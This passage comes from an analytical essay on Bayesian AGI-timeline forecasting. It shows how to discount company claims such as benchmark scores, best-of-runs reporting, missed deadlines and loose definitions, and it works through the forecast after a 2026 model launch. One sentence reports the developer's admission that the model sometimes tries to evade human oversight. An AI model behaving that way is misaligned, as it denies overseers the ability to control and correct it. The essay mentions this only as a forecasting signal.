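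The September declarations were linked in this way. Lochmiller's company built OpenAI's data centre, Huang's supplied the chips, and Brockman shared Huang's post. Spending may not be independent confirmation either. As Sarma and colleagues observe, the firms that invest the largest sums often make the most aggressive timeline claims, so the investment and the claims reinforce each other. Praise from a rival or a long-standing critic would deserve its own ratio, because those speakers usually have reasons to withhold praise.

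### Results that the trend already implied

A record score is news only to the extent that it differs from what the forecaster expected. If her forecast already assumes that AI will keep improving at its recent pace, she counts the same progress twice if she raises the forecast because AI improved at that pace.

Forecasters can make the correction by comparing a model's score with the recent trend. Astra's overall score on Epoch AI's index was 166, almost exactly the 165.8 that the trend implied. If the pace had doubled in June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the best score would have reached 169.1.

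Suppose measured scores scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 2 points, roughly what Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 (159.3 to 165.8) implies. Under a normal distribution, the likelihood ratio for a doubled pace against a steady one is

exp{−[(166 − 169.1)² − (166 − 165.8)²] / (2 × 2²)} ≈ 0.3.

A forecaster who gave the doubled pace a 20% chance should lower it to about 7%. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the likelihood ratio would be 0.6 and the chance would fall only to 13%. In both cases, the model's result was evidence against a sudden acceleration, even though the model set an overall record. The test covers only public models over three months, whereas METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled covers a year and includes unreleased models.

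### Scores from favourable conditions

Reporting only the best of several runs raises the score and also makes it less informative. Suppose a model's scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a forecaster wants to know whether the model's true average is 62% or 60%. The developer reports a score above 63%.

A single run has a 31% chance of scoring that high if the average is 62% and a 7% chance if it is 60%, a ratio of 4.6. If the developer published the best of ten runs, the chances are 98% and 50%, and the ratio falls to about 2. A forecaster who doesn't know the number of runs should use a ratio between 2 and 4.6, closer to 2 if the developer tends to report maximums.

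When scores differ because of the harness, it is better to use the score whose conditions match the forecasting question. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve its ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in the Standard harness, so 62.7% is the relevant score for forecasting AGI. The 99.9% score is the relevant one for forecasting what companies will build with Astra next year.

### Deadlines that have not passed

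A prediction's slippage ratio is unknown until the event happens. Leaving out unfulfilled predictions makes speakers look more punctual than they are, because the slowest events are the last to be recorded.

Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use survival analysis, which counts each patient for as long as the researchers followed them. A forecaster can do the same with predictions. Seven of the leaders' predictions already have slippage ratios, though three of those are only minimums. The forecaster can add two open predictions: Altman's automated researcher by March 2028, with 45% of its allotted time gone by late November 2026, and Anthropic's "powerful AI" by early 2027, with about 80% gone.

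At each ratio where an event happened, the forecaster divides the number of predictions that remained unfulfilled by the number she was still following just before. She then multiplies these fractions together.

| Slippage ratio | Event | Predictions still followed | Share still unfulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Significant discoveries | 9 | 8/9 = 89% |
| 0.9 | Research intern | 6 | 89% × 5/6 = 74% |
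| 1.6 | Millennium problem | 5 | 74% × 4/5 = 59% |
| 4 | Chess champion | 1 | 0% |

On this estimate, 26% of the events happen by the deadline. Counting only the four completed predictions would give 50%. If an executive with this record predicted an event within 24 months, the forecaster would give it a 26% chance of happening on time and a 41% chance within about 38 months.

Nine hand-picked predictions, from Simon's to Altman's, are far too few to make these percentages reliable, and the last row depends entirely on chess. The method also assumes that open predictions have the same prospects as the others at the same stage. This assumption would be wrong if leaders save their most distant dates for the hardest goals.

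A prediction can also help to make itself true. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore as saying that his forecast of ever denser computer chips became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies planned around it. This is a reason to shorten the expected delay for a developer's own targets, but not for its predictions about everyone else.

### Definitions that do not match

A declaration can be strong evidence that AI has met the speaker's definition and still reveal little about the forecaster's.

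Suppose any system that meets the forecaster's strict definition also meets the company's loose one. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the company's system meets the strict definition and, if it doesn't, a 70% chance that it meets the loose one. The company declares success with probability 0.9 if the system meets the loose definition and 0.2 if it doesn't. A declaration raises her confidence that the system meets the loose definition from 73% to 92%. For the strict definition, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 1.3, so her estimate rises only from 10% to 13%.

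Mismatches are common because people use "AGI" for different stages of the same process. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its use in widespread products and its measurable effects on the economy. By that account, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. A company's declaration is at best evidence about the first stage, so someone forecasting unemployment should discount it more than someone forecasting benchmark scores.

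### Three ways to treat company statements

Some forecasters ignore what companies say about timelines. They argue that nobody asks tobacco companies whether smoking is safe, and that executives with shares to sell have an obvious reason to give early dates. When the ratio is close to 1, ignoring these statements barely changes the forecast. Sarma and colleagues rate specific timeline predictions, from any source, among the least robust signals, well below trends in computing power. But a forecaster who ignores every company statement also misses accurate scores, admissions against interest and the evidence in a company's silence.

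Others treat insiders as the best informed, because developers see new models months early and outside experts have repeatedly underestimated benchmark results. Similarly, it seems reasonable to ask carmakers how fast cars will be in five years, even if one wouldn't ask them about road deaths. But carmakers would also gain from promising faster cars, which weakens the comparison.

Insiders can also be sincerely wrong. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial is still a reason to be careful with people's estimates of their own productivity. Forecasters who trust insiders must also choose which of their statements to trust. In 2025, critics of short timelines pointed to reports that OpenAI expected revenue of only $100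 billion to $120 billion in 2029, less than half of Microsoft's revenue at the time. One defender replied that investors wouldn't have believed a higher figure. That may be true, but a forecaster who accepts a company's bold statements and explains away its modest ones is no longer using what the company says as evidence.

Discounting by kind of claim keeps most of the useful information from both approaches. It lets the forecaster accept a confirmed score, give little weight to a slogan and move a predicted date later. But she has to choose the ratios herself, so she can pick ones that give the answer she already wanted. Writing the ratios down before the launch, for weak results as well as strong ones, makes this harder.

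Another response is to collect timeline estimates from people with no stake in the answer. The Singularity Index is one attempt at this. It combines public evidence about the best models with expert judgement to estimate, as a number between 0 and 1, how much of the distance to superintelligence AI has already covered. Its publisher doesn't train AI models but has declared a financial interest, because it gives away the basic reading and charges for the analysis behind it. The publisher argues that selling analysis rewards accuracy and doesn't favour any particular date. That is only partly convincing, since people would probably pay more to follow superintelligence if they thought it was near.

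When the publisher described the index, the first full round of expert answers was still incomplete and the early panel was small. The publisher admits that independence removes only one bias and that its choice of experts could introduce others. More seriously, the index doesn't define its endpoint precisely or give a date, so nobody can score it against what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel already offers dated forecasts on fixed questions, although it includes some people from the industry.

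### The cost of each mistake

Suppose a government agency can spend $10 million now on staff who can test AI systems. If AI has reached a dangerous threshold and the agency is unprepared, it will lose $80 million. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance that AI has reached the threshold exceeds 10/80, or 12.5%.

After the successful independent test, the chance is 47%. An agency that dismisses the result as marketing and keeps its estimate at 10% won't prepare. Its expected loss is 0.47 × $80 million, or about $38 million, which is $28 million more than the cost of preparing.

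Now suppose preparation costs $40 million and the only evidence is the company's declaration. The chance is 14%, so the expected loss without preparation is about $11 million. An agency that takes the declaration at face value and prepares spends about $29 million more than the expected loss, so discounting too little can cost as much as discounting too much.

Real decisions are rarely so symmetrical. Sarma and colleagues point out that the harm from preparing too little would be vivid and easy to blame on someone, while the harm from preparing too much is diffuse. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, for example, and nobody can count the inventions researchers never pursued. Sarma and colleagues recommend investments useful on any timeline, such as the expertise to evaluate AI systems.

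These costs should affect the decision but not the probability estimate. A cautious agency can reasonably prepare for an event with a 5% chance, but calling the chance 30% to justify the spending would mislead everyone else who uses the forecast.

### The Astra launch, worked through

The forecaster who began 3 September 2026 with a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 can now calculate what probability she should have ended up with. She uses the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Each ratio compares how likely a claim was if AGI arrives by the end of 2028 with how likely it was if AGI arrives later or never.

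She sorts the launch's claims by kind into three sets of measured scores, a claimed discovery about prime numbers, a company figure about chips and a status declaration. She also lists the missing GDPval score as an omission and, a few days later, adds Epoch AI's overall score.

The table gives her central ratios and the ones she would get if she treated every claim as separate and surprising. Each ratio is conditional on the rows above it. The sceptical and trusting columns show the ratios two other forecasters might choose.

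| Evidence | No corrections | Central | Sceptical | Trusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| FrontierMath and other records | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| AutomationBench | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Prime number results | 1.3 | 1.05 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 100,000 GPUs | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "AGI era" | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| No GDPval score | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
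| Overall score on trend | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| All together | 8.4 | 1.23 | 0.89 | 3.0 |
| AGI by the end of 2028 | 68% | 24% | 18% | 43% |

ARC Prize ran the ARC-AGI-3 test itself, so the forecaster accepts the score. In the Standard harness, Astra more than doubled the best earlier score in OpenAI's table, a larger gain than she expected. She puts the chance of a jump this large at 25% if AGI is coming by 2028 and 20% otherwise. The ratio is only 1.25 because puzzles with fixed rules differ greatly from most paid work.

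*FrontierMath and other records.* Astra solved about four more FrontierMath problems than the Fable models did. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra and 70.2% for Opus 5. A forecaster who believed in the trend would have expected gains of this size.

Astra scored 41.4% on the business tasks in AutomationBench, compared with 31.4% for Fable 5.1 and 18.1% for Sol. The test is closer to the Charter's definition than puzzles are, and an outside run on private tasks later confirmed the score. But Astra failed more than half of the tasks.

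Besides the result on small gaps between primes, OpenAI said Astra had improved a term in a bound on large gaps that had stood for more than 80 years. OpenAI published both proofs. The forecaster already knew from August's ten results that Astra could do research mathematics, so these two added little new evidence of that.

The number of GPUs reflects what OpenAI spent, and forecasters already knew about its data centre. Brockman didn't define the "AGI era", and he would probably have said much the same about any strong model.

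The missing GDPval score counts slightly against early AGI, because the test is so close to the Charter's definition. By the evening of 3 September, the central ratios multiply to 1.37 and the forecast is 26%.

The forecaster gives a 20% chance that the pace of progress had doubled by September if AGI is coming by 2028, and a 5% chance otherwise. Astra's overall score is 0.3 times as likely if the pace had doubled as if it had stayed steady. The likelihood ratio is (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95), or about 0.9, which lowers the forecast of AGI by 2028 to 24%.

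Other outside results were mixed, so they don't change that figure. Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored about 90 Elo points above its predecessor on long office tasks, enough to win about 63% of direct comparisons, but slightly below it on the firm's version of GDPval.

OpenAI conceded in its launch material that Astra sometimes tries to evade human oversight, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. A company has little reason to invent that, so the admission is good evidence about how hard the model is to control. But it doesn't affect the timeline, because the admission seems about equally likely whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2045, which makes its likelihood ratio about 1.

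To update the rest of her timeline, the forecaster can shrink the chances for all later periods in the same proportion.

| AGI arrives | Before launch | Central | Sceptical | Trusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 20% | 24% | 18% | 43% |
| By the end of 2034 | 50% | 52% | 49% | 64% |
| By the end of 2050 | 80% | 81% | 80% | 86% |
| Median date | End of 2034 | Mid-2034 | Mid-2035 | Late 2030 |

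Under the central assumptions, one of the most celebrated launches in AI history moves the median date about six months earlier. The sceptic accepts every published score but moves the date later because he gives more weight to what was missing.

All three forecasters have the same facts, so the range from 18% to 43% comes entirely from their judgement. The trusting forecaster's ratios look moderate one at a time, but together they triple the odds. She can check them against what she expected before the launch. Her possible forecasts after it, weighted by their probability, have to average the 20% she started with. She must therefore have given a launch this impressive less than a 46% chance (20/43), because at 46% any weaker launch would have had to lower her forecast of AGI by 2028 to zero. If she gave it a 25% chance, weaker launches should have lowered her forecast to 12% on average.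 If she wouldn't have gone that low, her ratios are too high.

The central forecaster passes this check more easily. If she gave a launch like Astra's a 50% chance, a weaker launch should have lowered her estimate from 20% to about 16%. She could still be wrong, because her 20% and her ratios were invented. Her answer also excludes everything that came later, including the Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September. OpenAI has since replaced the model with GPT-6.2 Astra.

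### Questions that need outside verification

A forecaster can avoid part of the discount by choosing a better question. "Will OpenAI announce AGI by 2028?" is mostly about OpenAI's publicity. A better question specifies the ability, the test conditions, the deadline and a judge whom the developer doesn't control. It should also stay open for some months after the event's deadline to give the judge time.

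Some useful questions depend on private records. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise long timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Outsiders can't measure that, because the best evidence is in the developers' code and research logs. A question about it should require an auditor with access to those records and specify what happens if the developer refuses. Counting a refusal as "no" would be simple, but forecasters would then be partly predicting whether the developer will grant access.

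The ratios in the next table are illustrative starting points for a forecast of AGI within a few years. A forecaster would need different ratios for a narrower question, such as whether a model can find flaws in software.

| Kind of claim | Usual discount | Evidence that would reduce it | Wording for a forecast question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | Small for the number itself, larger for its meaning. Ratio 1.0 to 1.3 | An outside run of the released model on private tasks, averaged over several runs | "Will ARC Prize report an average of at least 80% over three runs on ARC-AGI-3's private puzzles, in the Standard harness, for a model on public sale by 31 December 2027?" |
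| Claimed discovery | Small for "proved" with a formal proof, large for "first" and "on its own". Ratio 1.0 to 1.2 | A literature search by specialists, a record of human help and a list of failed attempts | "Will three specialists with no financial tie to the developer confirm in writing by 31 December 2027 that the result is correct and new, and that the main idea came from the AI system?" |
| Figure about the company's own work | Large, unless the company faces a penalty for misstating it. Ratio 1.0 to 1.1 | An audit, or the same figure in a document on which investors can sue | "Will an outside auditor with access to the company's code records report by 30 June 2028 that AI wrote at least 90% of the code merged in any quarter of 2027?" |
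| Status declaration | Almost complete for an informal remark. Ratio 0.7 to 1.1 | A definition fixed in advance and a ruling by independent judges | "Will a panel that no AI developer chose or paid find by 31 December 2028 that one AI system outperforms the median professional in at least half of a list of occupations published in 2026?" |
| Dated prediction | Stretch the time given, often by half or more, but less for a company's own targets | A good record on similar predictions and a public test set well before the deadline | "Will an outside evaluator confirm by 30 September 2028 that OpenAI had an automated researcher by 31 March 2028, using a test published before the end of 2027?" |
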